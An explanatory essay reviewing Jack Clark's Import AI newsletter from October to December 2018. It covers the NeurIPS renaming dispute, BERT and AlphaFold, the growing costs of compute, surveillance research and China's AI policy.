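# Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, October to December 2018

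## What was Import AI in late 2018, and what did it contain?

Import AI is Jack Clark's newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. In late 2018 it came out every week. Clark, a former technology journalist, was then working at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. Each issue summarised about half a dozen new papers, products and government documents, gave an opinion on most of them, and ended with a short piece of science fiction. Issues 114 to 127 appeared in the last three months of 2018.

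A single issue could cover a wide range of subjects. In *Import AI 119*, Clark covered a list of research requests by East African technologists, a system for spotting thefts on camera, and a German politician's call for billions in state spending. He had plenty of research to choose from. In issue 114, he reported that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, had risen from 250 in 2015 to 1,600 in 2018.

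Clark's *Import AI 106* (2018) is dated August 6 and Clark's *Import AI 122* (2018) is dated November 26, an average of one issue a week. At that pace, the first issue would have come out around the beginning of August 2016, but this assumes that Clark missed no weeks in two years, which is a large assumption. Clark left OpenAI at the end of 2020, co-founded the rival company Anthropic the following year, and continued the newsletter.

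In *Import AI 127*, the last issue of 2018, Clark wrote that people who build AI should acknowledge that the technology is political and act accordingly, which meant talking more to the public and to policymakers. This was by then part of his job as OpenAI's Director of Policy, which he had held for about a month. He announced the promotion in issue 122, after eight of the quarter's fourteen issues had come out. His interests probably changed little with the new title, since in issue 114 he mentioned having testified at one of three hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held that year.

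Clark listed two aims for his new job. One was "building international AI measurement and analysis infrastructure", meaning ways for governments and others to track what AI systems can do. The other was to deal with dual use, the fact that the same technique can serve harmless and harmful ends. He asked readers to send ideas for both. The first aim matters when using the newsletter as evidence, because Clark consistently welcomed new benchmarks and metrics, and promoting such tools was part of his job from November at the latest.

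### The shape of an issue

A typical item has a headline, a teaser line, a few short labelled paragraphs on method and results, a closing paragraph headed "Why it matters", and a link to the original. An item in issue 116 on drones and forest fires shows how much detail this format could hold. Researchers at Stanford University had simulated a wildfire on a grid and trained simulated aircraft to follow it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An aircraft lost points for straying from the advancing edge of the fire, banking steeply, flying close to another aircraft or being near too many cells that were not burning. In one version the aircraft acted only on their current observations, and in another they also built up a shared map of the fire's estimated location. Both versions beat a hand-programmed controller, and the one with the map performed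 slightly better in the end but took longer to train. Clark pointed out that the researchers had not compared the system with human performance, and said he would stay sceptical until somebody tried it with real drones.

The summaries are often careful but hasty in places. Issue 114 calls the same dataset both HotpotQA and HotspotQA. Issue 123 gives a medical classifier's score as ".095", clearly meaning 0.95, since the score was 0.84 with less training data and 0.96 with more. Readers who need exact numbers have to go to the papers.

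Eleven of the fourteen issues (all but 117, 118 and 124) have a section headed "AI Policy", which Matthew van der Merwe wrote and Clark lightly edited. Clark introduced it each time with "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me". Van der Merwe wrote his own "Why it matters" paragraphs and referred to himself as "I", so his opinions are easy to mistake for Clark's. In issue 120, for example, van der Merwe discusses a survey of several million people on whom a self-driving car should spare, and says he is "not convinced" that machine ethics should mirror popular opinion. Clark sometimes added comments under his own name. In issue 119, after van der Merwe called the European Union's caution about regulating AI "probably a good thing", Clark added that Europe had a habit of regulating the effects of technologies developed elsewhere. Clark also wrote policy items outside the section.

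Six issues carry news from OpenAI under a separate label. The items include research, such as CoinRun, a game for testing whether a trained system can cope with new situations, and publicity, such as a Vice documentary about OpenAI's video-game project.

Every issue ends with "Tech Tales", a very short story by Clark followed by a list of the things that inspired it. The one in issue 125 starts from overfitting, a technical problem in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does badly elsewhere. In the story, once more than half the cars on a road drive themselves, they behave too much alike and fall into strange collective habits. The manufacturers therefore sign "chaos accords" that fix how much randomness each will put into its cars. Buyers like the variety and want more. Cars begin to adapt to their owners and learn from one another, and eventually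 they sell their driving skills to other cars. By the end, the fleet as a whole behaves intelligently, although no single car is intelligent. The stories let Clark follow a paper's consequences further than would be appropriate in a summary, and he did not present this one as a forecast.

### "The industrialization of AI"

This phrase, or a variant of it, recurs throughout the quarter. The clearest case is in issue 118, where Clark described how engineers at Airbnb, the home-rental company, had rebuilt the search engine that ranks homes for visitors. The original engine used a hand-written formula. Its replacement, a gradient-boosted decision tree (a model that adds up many small branching rules learned from data), brought one of the largest jumps in bookings in the company's history. When the gains levelled off, the team turned to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal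 weights to fit examples. They began with a single-layer network, tried something more elaborate, and finally settled on a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on ten times as much data. A typical version took in 195 facts about each listing, including price, amenities and past bookings.

Clark concluded from this that researchers value new methods that work on small problems, while companies value simple methods that scale. He also predicted that a company whose revenue depends on deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) would keep paying for it whatever governments did, so each paper of this kind made an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, less likely. No such winter has come in the eight years since. The Airbnb paper was weak evidence for his prediction, though. The company disclosed only relative gains, not absolute figures, and the engineers' long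 list of failed attempts suggests that other firms would not find the change easy.

Clark used the phrase more loosely in other issues. He applied it to a speed test for phones (issue 115), a Washington think tank's paper on AI and competition (116) and Facebook's release of free speech-recognition software (126). In these cases it meant little more than that AI was leaving the laboratory. He used it better in issue 121, where he applied it to something that can be tracked, the time needed to train a standard image-recognition network to a reasonable accuracy. This had taken around 29 hours in late 2015 and one hour in mid-2017, and Sony's researchers had now done it in 224 seconds.

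### The fourteen issues

The date of issue 122 is Clark's own. The others follow from the weekly count.

| Issue | Date (2018) | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | October 1 | BigGAN's realistic synthetic images; a dataset of questions that need several documents to answer; a House subcommittee's call for a national AI strategy |
| 115 | October 8 | UK defence researchers on why AI is hard to use in war; the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems to 2042; an AI speed test run on over 10,000 phones |
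| 116 | October 15 | Robots to resupply British troops; a robot-hacking contest; Google's withdrawal from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract |
| 117 | October 22 | Google's language model BERT; lip-reading in Mandarin; searching camera footage by a person's height and clothing colour |
| 118 | October 29 | Airbnb's search engine; BabyAI, a test of how efficiently systems learn instructions; students building drones from scratch |
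| 119 | November 5 | Research needs in East Africa; Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to send notifications; Baidu joins the Partnership on AI |
| 120 | November 12 | A flaw in a well-known test of common sense; Xi Jinping on AI; the self-driving-car ethics survey |
| 121 | November 19 | Sony's 224-second training run; a StarCraft II player from Berkeley; Germany's €3 billion for AI |
| 122 | November 26 | Google's GPipe, for training very large networks; the research group MIRI stops publishing by default; Clark's promotion |
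| 123 | December 3 | DeepMind's plan for reward modelling; Nick Bostrom on technologies that could destroy civilization; AI in Facebook's data centres |
| 124 | December 10 | A measure of quality for synthetic video; a self-driving racing car; a dataset of cursive Japanese |
| 125 | December 17 | NVIDIA's synthetic faces; fooling text classifiers with misspellings; Microsoft's call for rules on face recognition |
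| 126 | December 24 | Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce; draft EU ethics guidelines; reviewers reject a lip-reading paper as mere engineering |
| 127 | December 31 | BERT improves document search; a harder test of image captioning; the AI Now Institute's case for regulation |

### How NIPS became NeurIPS

Neural Information Processing Systems, the main conference in the field, changed its short name from NIPS to NeurIPS that quarter after seven months of argument. Clark mentioned the change only in a parenthesis in issue 123, in an item on satellite pictures of disaster damage, where he described NeurIPS as "a prominent AI conference, formerly named NIPS".

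The acronym had worried people from the start. An organiser's recollection on a Caltech page has the founders almost changing the name before the first meeting, in Denver, because "nips" had once been a slur for a nationality. They judged that use long abandoned and kept it. The later trouble came mostly from the word's other meaning, as slang for nipples. Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018), in *What's in a name?*, listed what this had led to: lewd T-shirts at the 2017 conference, a pre-conference event called TITS, and faculty advisers who sent students links to a pornography site at nips.com. They also reported that Elon Musk had joked about the acronym on stage. (Gizmodo's *‘NIPS’ AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests Over Gross Acronym* places Musk at an associated event, after first calling him a keynote speaker.)

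In April 2018 the conference's board said it was considering a change, and more than 120 academics at Johns Hopkins University signed a letter asking for one. The board then surveyed people who had attended in the previous five years, and 2,270 answered. According to Wikipedia's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 1,881 of them were men, of whom 28% wanted a new name and 55% did not. Among the 294 women, 44% were for a change and 40% against. On October 23 the board announced that it would keep the name "for now", since the poll had produced neither a clear consensus nor a good alternative. Across the whole survey, about half of respondents opposed a change and under a third supported one, so Synced (2018), a technology news site, can't be right that the two sides were almost equal in number, although that is roughly true of the women.

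One argument for keeping the name was continuity. The organisers' summary, which Packt Hub quoted, mentioned respect for an intellectual tradition and "the strong brand that comes with this tradition". Others feared that people would no longer recognise a leading conference under a new name. Some argued, more sceptically, that with so many languages in the world, any acronym will offend in one of them. Quartz's *From ISIS to NIPS* quoted a respondent who proposed a random string of characters instead, and a woman who found it offensive that the board was considering a change at all.

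Witten and colleagues, who included the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar and Google's Jeff Dean, criticized the survey on two grounds. The first was that it polled past attendees, which left out anyone who had stayed away because of the name or the culture around it. This seems to be a real bias, and the survey probably understated support for changing the name, though nobody can say by how much.

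[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. The paragraph below replaces that whole paragraph.]

Witten and colleagues, including the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar and Google's Jeff Dean, criticized the survey on two grounds. The first was that it polled past attendees, which left out anyone the name, or the culture around it, had kept away. This bias probably understated support for a change, though nobody can say by how much.

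Their second objection was to how the board counted opinions. The board had compared the 130 women who supported a change with the 117 who opposed it and found the numbers similar. Witten and colleagues replied that one person's feeling of being marginalised should weigh more than another's preference for the status quo, and that a majority vote should not settle a harm to a minority. They called the board's analysis statistically faulty, but this part of their complaint is moral, and someone could accept every number and still disagree. They were more convincing about the board's promises of childcare, mentoring and a stronger code of conduct, which the board had presented as an alternative to a new name even though it could do both.

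Anandkumar started a petition, *#ProtestNIPS* (2018), on October 24. It had more than 1,200 signatures within days, according to The Register (2018), and close to 2,000 by mid-November. The board's president, Terrence Sejnowski, defended the survey to The Register as open and fair. Anandkumar told Gizmodo about harassment on social media and about women whom senior men had ordered not to sign.

The board relented on November 16 and changed the conference's acronym to "NeurIPS", keeping the full name. That date comes from the board's statement, as reproduced in Madan's *'NIPS' AI Conference Changes Name*. Wikipedia gives November 17, which may reflect the email that members received over the weekend, described in Synced's *Name Flip-Flop* (2018). The board presented the change as catching up with its community, where people had begun to write "NeurIPS" unprompted. One of them, Peter Henderson,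 had bought neurips.com to host the conference's content "until the board catches up". He gave the address to the foundation that runs the conference.

A year later, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued against the renaming in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. In his introduction to the post, Aaronson remarked that the new acronym stressed the "neural" side of the conference, which he had been told the conference had moved away from. The conference kept its standing despite fears that a new name would damage it. The first meeting under the new acronym, held in Montreal from December 3 to 8, drew a record 8,300 registered attendees and 4,854 submissions, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 Conference Review*. The conference still uses the name (NeurIPS, 2026).

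## How did it treat the quarter's two best-known research results, BERT and AlphaFold?

Clark gave BERT a full item in issue 117, eleven days after Google researchers posted the language model online on October 11, 2018. He had no item that quarter on AlphaFold. DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, used that system to win a contest to predict the shapes of proteins at the start of December.

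### How BERT works

Earlier language models mostly learned by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. This suits a system that writes, but one that interprets sentences does better with the words on both sides. Simply providing both sides fails in a network with many layers, because information about each word passes to its neighbours and back, so the network can copy the answer instead of working it out. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by hiding the words the network has to predict.

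During training, BERT has to guess a random 15% of the words in each passage. If the missing word is "dog" in the paper's example sentence, "my dog is hairy", a left-to-right model can use only "my", which almost any noun can follow. BERT can also use "is hairy", which narrows the choice to things that can be hairy, such as dogs, cats and arms. Blanks never appear in real use, so the researchers replaced only 80% of the words to be guessed with a blank. Another 10% became a random word (as in "my dog is apple", where "apple" replaces "hairy"), and 10% stayed as they were.

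BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction. It received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text, which was true half the time. The researchers thought this would help with tasks that depend on how two sentences relate, such as matching a question to its answer. When they left it out, the score on one such test fell by 3.5 points, and the scores on two others by about half a point. Using the text on both sides of a word mattered much more. When they removed that too, the score on a standard question-answering test fell by a further ten points. In 2019 a team from Facebook and the University of Washington retrained BERT more thoroughly, under the name RoBERTa, and found instead that dropping next-sentence prediction did no harm and sometimes helped slightly.

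All this is pre-training, on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task, with one small layer added at the end. To answer a question from a paragraph, for example, BERT produces a list of numbers *T*ᵢ for each word *i*. Fine-tuning learns one more list, *S*, and the probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

P(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

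where the sum runs over every word in the paragraph. The better a word's numbers match *S*, the likelier the answer starts there. Another list does the same for the last word. Asked where water droplets collide with ice crystals, the system should pick out "within a cloud". Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's specialised AI chips, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor.

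Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable weights inside a network). The larger one set records on eleven tasks, including these:

| Test | Previous best | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, a collection of language tasks | 72.8 | 80.4 | not given |
| SQuAD 1.1, finding answers in Wikipedia paragraphs | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SWAG, choosing the likeliest next event | 59.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 (one expert), 88.0 (five annotators) |

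The SQuAD figure comes from seven copies of BERT working together, with some extra training data.

### Clark's account, and "AI Feudalism"

Eleven days after the BERT paper came out, Clark announced that language modelling was entering its "ImageNet-boom era", a reference to the collection of labelled images that set off the rush into deep learning in 2012. That was a good call, but his view of BERT's score on SWAG, a test released earlier that year, held up less well. He thought the score significant because SWAG was meant to defeat systems that exploit statistical quirks in a dataset. On a harder version released in 2019, people scored over 95% and BERT under 50%, so BERT had probably learned the first version's quirks.

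Clark compared BERT with its predecessors and wrote that it most resembled OpenAI's work on pre-training. He didn't mention in the item that OpenAI employed him, but the credit was fair. Devlin and colleagues had made their smaller model the same size as OpenAI's GPT so that they could compare the two, and they described the designs as nearly identical apart from which words the network could use as context.

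Clark attributed BERT's gains mainly to the new training exercises, and also to a larger model and more computing power. In the paper, GPT averaged 75.2 across eight of the GLUE tasks, the BERT of the same size 79.6 and the larger BERT 81.9. About two-thirds of the improvement came without a bigger network, although BERT had also trained on more text than GPT.

Clark worried about compute, though. The larger BERT model had trained for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs (64 chips), which he thought put such work out of reach of researchers with few resources. If Google released the trained model, others would have to pay only for fine-tuning. But he was uneasy about researchers living on "crumbs from rich organizations' tables", and suggested that 2018 might be the year in which "AI Feudalism" emerged. His own employer, OpenAI, was helping to widen the gap between rich organizations and other researchers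 by training large models itself, and would announce GPT-2 the following February.

BERT was a rather weak example of that gap. Training it on sixteen TPUs for four days took 1,536 TPU-hours, which would have cost between $7,000 and $10,000 at the $4.50 to $6.50 an hour that Google charged in 2018. That is too much for most students but not for a well-funded university laboratory. The trial runs before the final one probably cost more, and the four-day figure doesn't include them.

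Google released the code and the trained models less than two weeks after issue 117, and BERT-sized models later became very cheap to train. In 2023 the company MosaicML spent about $20 training a model from scratch to match the smaller BERT. By then the gap between companies and universities was in much larger models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger BERT, for anyone to download. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. University researchers with enough hardware can study and adapt such a model, but few could train one, so they depend on companies being willing to release them. This is close to what Clark meant by feudalism, although companies have given away more than he feared.

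### The worry in later issues

By issue 122 (November 26), Clark no longer thought that releasing trained models would be enough. He was discussing GPipe, Google's software for training networks too big for one chip. GPipe gives each chip a consecutive group of the network's layers and cuts the training data into small portions, so the first chip can start on a new portion while the second works on the previous one. With four times as many chips, training ran 3.5 times as fast, and eight chips could hold a model of almost 2 billion parameters. Google used GPipe to raise the record accuracy on ImageNet from 82.7% to 84.3%.

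The winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest used 4 million parameters, and the 2017 winner used 145.8 million. Clark wrote that universities could hardly do the same research as companies at this scale, and he feared that the field would split into hostile camps. Free models would help but would not address the cause, and he wanted a policy solution, such as more money for academia. The US government did not start a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, until January 2024. The pilot still depends partly on companies' willingness to contribute computing time.

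He saw the split again in issue 126 (December 24). The International Conference on Learning Representations had rejected a DeepMind paper on lip-reading whose results were far better than any before. One commenter thought the engineering was excellent but found it hard to see how others could build on it. Clark took this as a sign of tension between "small compute" researchers, who invent methods and try them on modest datasets, and "big compute" researchers, who scale methods up.

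One rejection is weak evidence for that. BERT also largely made known ideas work at scale, yet its paper (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) won the award for best long paper at a leading conference on language processing in June 2019. Reviewers at two conferences in different fields may simply have had different tastes. But anyone could download BERT and build on it, whereas the lip-reading paper's reviewers had objected that others couldn't reuse that work. If that explains the different outcomes, a large laboratory can meet the objection by releasing more.

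Issue 127 (December 31) showed why a company might want models like BERT. Google researchers had built a search system in which several AI agents reworded a query and another agent combined the results. They then replaced the combining agent with BERT, which took the query and a document as input and estimated whether the document was a good response. Performance rose by 50 to 100% on three tests: finding the right paragraph for a Wikipedia heading, answering questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, and finding the papers that an academic article cites. When they also replaced the rewording agents with a standard method, performance fell by only 3 to 10%, which showed that nearly all the gain had come from off-the-shelf BERT.

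Clark concluded that large technology companies would be tempted to replace more and more hand-written software with very large trained models, each serving many purposes. His prediction held up well, as Google began using BERT in search in October 2019.

In the policy section of the same issue, van der Merwe summarised two responses, by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, to OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was growing about tenfold a year. According to the summary, chips were getting cheaper only slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and would reach about 1% of US GDP within five or six years. The trend therefore could not last. Van der Merwe also concluded that progress would slow sooner than people expected, and that the results would look disappointing for the money spent.

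One per cent of US GDP was then about $200 billion. The projection implies that the largest experiment of 2018 cost roughly $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a steep rise but still about three orders of magnitude below $200 billion. Carey and Garfinkel used the 1% figure to show that the trend had to break, and they were right. Van der Merwe's conclusion has not held up, because spending on the largest experiments grew more slowly than the trend and AI progress didn't slow with it. Part of the reason may be that the same result keeps getting cheaper to produce, as the $20 BERT suggests.

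### AlphaFold at CASP13

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in the laboratory is slow and difficult. Every two years, in a contest called CASP, research groups try to predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The 2018 contest, CASP13, drew 98 groups and used 84 proteins, which the assessors divided into 104 parts for scoring.

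*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) described how AlphaFold worked. AlphaFold first searched a database for related proteins in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these relatives, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Most earlier methods used such clues to predict which pairs of amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold's neural network instead estimated how far apart each pair was, giving a probability for each of 64 distances. Other software turned these probabilities into a score that was low when a shape agreed with the predicted distances. The system then took a rough starting shape and adjusted the angles along the chain, a little at a time, until the score stopped falling. It did this 5,000 times for each chain.

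The assessors ranked the groups by how much better their predictions were than the average entry. In the two harder categories combined, where there was no similar protein of known structure, or only one of doubtful use, AlphaFold scored 68.3 and the runner-up 48.2. It predicted 24 of the 43 parts in those categories with high accuracy, against 14 for the next best method. Senior and colleagues acknowledged that predictions of this kind were rarely close to experimental accuracy. On the easier proteins, AlphaFold came fourth if only each group's first prediction counted.

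Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist whose own entry had done poorly, wrote a long blog post after the meeting, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He judged the advance to be about twice what the field had recently managed between contests, but said the problem was not solved. He wasn't sure there had been any detectable progress toward the very precise local detail needed to design drugs.

AlQuraishi then criticized his own profession. A team of about ten people, most of them not protein specialists, had beaten dozens of academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades, and he called this "a serious indictment of academic science". The groups kept their ideas secret until each contest ended, so they learned from each other only once every two years. He thought that two of the groups, Jinbo Xu's and Yang Zhang's, might together have known enough to rival AlphaFold if they had shared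 their work. University laboratories also had almost no well-paid software engineers. He criticized drug companies just as harshly, because they had far more to gain from solving the problem than DeepMind's owner did and had hardly tried.

Clark worried about this gap, and AlQuraishi used the same image, fearing that industry would leave universities "mere breadcrumbs". But AlQuraishi explained the gap differently. AlphaFold's distance network trained in about five days on eight graphics processors, according to Senior and colleagues, which a university could easily afford. AlQuraishi credited about half of the improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, though he also thought DeepMind's computers and staff had let it try out ideas faster than anyone else. If he was right, the money Clark wanted for academia would have to pay for engineers as well as chips, and it would do nothing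 about the secrecy.

*Import AI* did not report AlphaFold's result in 2018. Issues 123 to 127, which cover the weeks after the contest, don't contain the words "AlphaFold", "protein" or "CASP". They do mention DeepMind, in the item on lip-reading and in one on AI safety.

Two years later, Clark led *Import AI 226* (December 2020) with the next AlphaFold, under the headline "DeepMind cracks the protein folding problem". He reported an average error of about 1.6 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. In 2018 AlQuraishi had guessed that predicting proteins' overall shapes might be solved in four years if the trend held, and DeepMind took two. Clark called the system one of the purest examples of the power of machine learning. Although it was the second AlphaFold to win the contest, he also called it "very much a 'v1' system", meaning that much remained to improve, such as modelling how proteins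 move.

DeepMind published that system's code in 2021 and has since put predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. Its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A third version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules.

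## What did it report about surveillance and China?

*Import AI* mostly treated surveillance and China as separate subjects. Clark wrote about surveillance technology, usually in short items on research papers from India, China and Europe. Van der Merwe, who wrote the policy section, contributed most of the items on China as a power in AI. Neither wrote an item about Xinjiang, the region in western China where police were already using cameras and databases to control the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people.

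### Searching camera footage for a person

In issue 117 (October 22, 2018), Clark reported on a system that searches security-camera footage for someone who fits a description. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Video using Height, Color and Gender* (Galiyawala, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the kind of description an eyewitness gives, such as a woman 160 to 180 cm tall in a pink top.

The system works by elimination. A neural network called Mask R-CNN traces the outline of every person in a frame. The software calculates each person's height from the head and feet of the outline and the camera's known position and angle, then discards anyone outside the height range being searched for. If several people remain, a second network classifies the colour of a patch of clothing on the torso. If there is still more than one match, a third network estimates each person's gender.

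The researchers tried this on video of 41 people, each with a description. Clark correctly reported that the system found 28 of them, but that count includes people it picked out only some of the time. It found 19 people in more than 60% of frames and four in fewer than 30%, including one in only 8%. In earlier checks, the colour network had been right 71% of the time and the gender network 68%. The system cannot recover from an early mistake, because later steps consider only the people who are left. In one clip it identified a woman's pink top as black and brown, perhaps because her brown hair hung over it.

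Clark doubted that anyone would deploy the system yet, but thought it "good enough" for many surveillance purposes, since human analysts could reject the false positives. But analysts wouldn't catch the 13 people it missed, because they wouldn't see anyone the software had already discarded. The test was also easier than a real search, because the person was always somewhere in the clip. Thousands of men on a city's cameras would fit the description "170 to 190 cm, black top".

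### Recognising a disguised face

In issue 122 (November 26), Clark covered a competition in recognising people who have changed their appearance. For *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2018) collected 11,157 photographs of 1,000 people, mostly celebrities. The set includes ordinary portraits, pictures of the same people with beards, veils, sunglasses or heavy make-up, and pictures of lookalikes.

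The twelve entries had to determine whether two photographs showed the same person. A typical entry found the face in each photograph, used neural networks to turn it into a list of numbers, and accepted the pair if the two lists were similar enough. A looser similarity threshold accepts more genuine pairs (those showing the same person) but also more false ones. The organisers therefore fixed the false acceptance rate at 1 in 100 and then at 1 in 1,000, and measured the share of genuine pairs each entry accepted.

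| Genuine pairs accepted | At 1 false acceptance in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes, best entry | 96.80% | 57.64% |
| Disguises, best entry | 90.65% | 80.56% |
| Disguises, as Clark reported | 87.82% | 77.06% |
| Disguises, an older network (VGG-Face) | 31.52% | 15.72% |

Clark's figures for disguises belong to the runner-up, a Russian team that had won the lookalike test. He probably read both pairs of numbers from the same row. This is a small error, but he also called lookalikes the relatively easy task and disguises the harder one, which is true only at the looser setting. At the stricter setting, the best entry accepted far fewer genuine pairs in the lookalike test than in the disguise test.

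Clark was right to want a larger test, with tens of thousands of people filmed by real public cameras, because searching a crowd is much harder than comparing two photographs. At a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, a camera that compared 100,000 passers-by with one wanted person's photograph would wrongly flag about 100 people. The best entries also struggled when something covered the eyes, so people could make themselves harder to recognize by wearing sunglasses.

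### Lip-reading and abandoned bags

The other surveillance item in issue 117 was about lip-reading. *LRW-1000* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 745,187 clips from Chinese television news, in which more than 2,000 people speak a total of 1,000 different Mandarin words. Clark reported these numbers correctly. He gave the best system's accuracy as 63.5%, which is how often the right word was among its five guesses. Its first guess was right 38% of the time. The 38% figure is the one to compare with the 90% that Clark mentioned for earlier datasets, some of which contained ten phrases.

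Clark wrote that the researchers had alluded to surveillance when they listed "analysis of silent movies" among the uses of lip-reading. This reading is a stretch, since they may have meant old films. Still, someone could run such a system on security footage without sound. Going by Yang and colleagues' results, the camera's angle would be a bigger problem than its resolution. Accuracy was 31% when the image of the mouth was less than 50 pixels across, but only 16% when the speaker's head was turned by 60 degrees or more.

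In issue 119 (November 5), Clark described a system for spotting abandoned or stolen belongings. It keeps two models of the background, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. An object that has blended into the fast model but still stands out against the slow one has stopped moving. The system treats whoever spends the most time near the object as the owner, and tracks that person to determine whether they have left it briefly, abandoned it or had it stolen. According to Clark, the system got top scores on an older set of videos called PETS2006. On new footage from college campuses, it was only 50% accurate at detecting when someone other than the owner had moved an object.

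### Does progress in computer vision make surveillance cheaper?

Clark thought these systems were mediocre but would improve along with the rest of computer vision. He suspected that the theft detector needed more data, possibly from pre-training. In issue 123 (December 3), he similarly argued that deep learning was making it cheaper to train software to spot particular things in satellite pictures, so more people could experiment with surveillance, for disaster relief and probably for war. He expected governments to gain much greater power to "surveil and control" their citizens, and wondered whether intelligence analysts would soon complain about losing their jobs to software.

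The person-search system supports the part about cost. Galiyawala and colleagues used a version of Mask R-CNN already trained on everyday photographs, and adapted a well-known image classifier for colour and gender. They did the training on one workstation, with a graphics card that NVIDIA had donated. Clark's guess about pre-training has some support too. *ZBS* (2023) describes a general method, with no training on the task itself, that found every abandoned object in PETS2006 without a false alarm. But this is weak evidence about recognising theft. PETS2006 also has only seven sequences, one of them with nothing abandoned, and the 2018 system had already done well on it.

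Stronger evidence came that same November, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best face-recognition software failed in 0.2% of searches of a large photo database, down from 4% in 2014. The photos were mostly good-quality police portraits, but a twentyfold improvement in four years is what we would expect if Clark's argument were right.

His guess about jobs looks weaker, because surveillance in Xinjiang took a great many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold had counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs there in roughly a year from 2016. Officers staffed checkpoints, visited homes and typed what they learned into a database. The government hired more people to act on the extra information that cheap cameras gave the police.

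In Clark's short story "The Watcher We Nationalized", at the end of issue 116 (October 15), a head of government starts each day with a search engine built from taps on the world's technology companies. Clark's list of inspirations for the story begins with PRISM, the American programme for collecting data from internet companies, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

### China as a power in AI

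Clark's main item on China, in issue 120 (November 12), covered an AI study session that Xi Jinping led for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. Using a translation of state media by the think tank New America, Clark reported that Xi had called AI a strategic technology and wanted China to invest in basic theory while exploiting its vast data and huge market. Xi also wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". Clark concluded that AI might be becoming a "positional geopolitical technology", one in which leaders want to be seen as ahead of their rivals. That was a good reading, given that the White House called its own AI plan *Winning the Race* in July 2025.

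Clark also left out Xi's call, reported in the official account, for AI to play a part in governing society, including extensive use in public safety. In China, public safety covers a great deal of police surveillance.

Van der Merwe wrote the items on business and trade. In issue 119 he noted, without comment, that the search company Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a mostly American group that develops ethical guidelines. Baidu left the group in 2020.

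Van der Merwe wrote twice about Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China. In issue 114 (October 1), he reported that Google's chief privacy officer had confirmed the project to the Senate but denied that a launch was close. He saw Google being criticised both for helping with censorship and for working with Beijing so soon after pulling out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By issue 123, Google employees had published a letter against Dragonfly, and van der Merwe compared their protest with the one that had ended Google's work on Maven. Within weeks The Intercept, which had revealed Dragonfly, reported that Google had in effect stopped work on it too, after a dispute with its own privacy staff. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the project was over.

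In issue 122 van der Merwe covered a US plan to extend export controls to AI, robotics, biotechnology and quantum computing. He called it further evidence of "AI nationalism", and said the controls would be hard to apply to AI because so much of it is software. The government has since mostly controlled hardware. In January 2020 it restricted one narrow kind of software, for analysing satellite and aerial images, but the main controls came in October 2022, on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration tried to extend controls to the trained weights of the most powerful models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule four months later. In January 2026 it also eased the limits on chips, allowing case-by-case approval for sales to China of the H200, a powerful NVIDIA chip.

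Van der Merwe's longest piece on China, in issue 127 (December 31), covers *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Lee argued that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation. He thought breakthroughs as big as deep learning were unlikely, so whoever applied existing methods fastest would succeed. In his view this favoured China, because it had tough entrepreneurs, many engineers, and internet companies that held more data than their American rivals.

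Van der Merwe contrasted this with a review in *Foreign Affairs*, whose authors questioned whether progress comes in rare breakthroughs. They pointed to a continuing run of smaller advances, such as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, and suggested that algorithms, hardware and talent might matter more than data. They also feared that talk of a race would push both countries to militarise AI and neglect safety. Lee opposed an arms race, but van der Merwe thought that his book's title, tone and predictions encouraged the idea.

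The critics were closer to the truth than Lee about discovery. Large language models changed the field within a few years, and companies trained them largely on public text, so private user data was less of an advantage than Lee expected. Chips became a bottleneck instead. Chinese companies have still come close to the American leaders, partly through the engineering talent that Lee emphasised.

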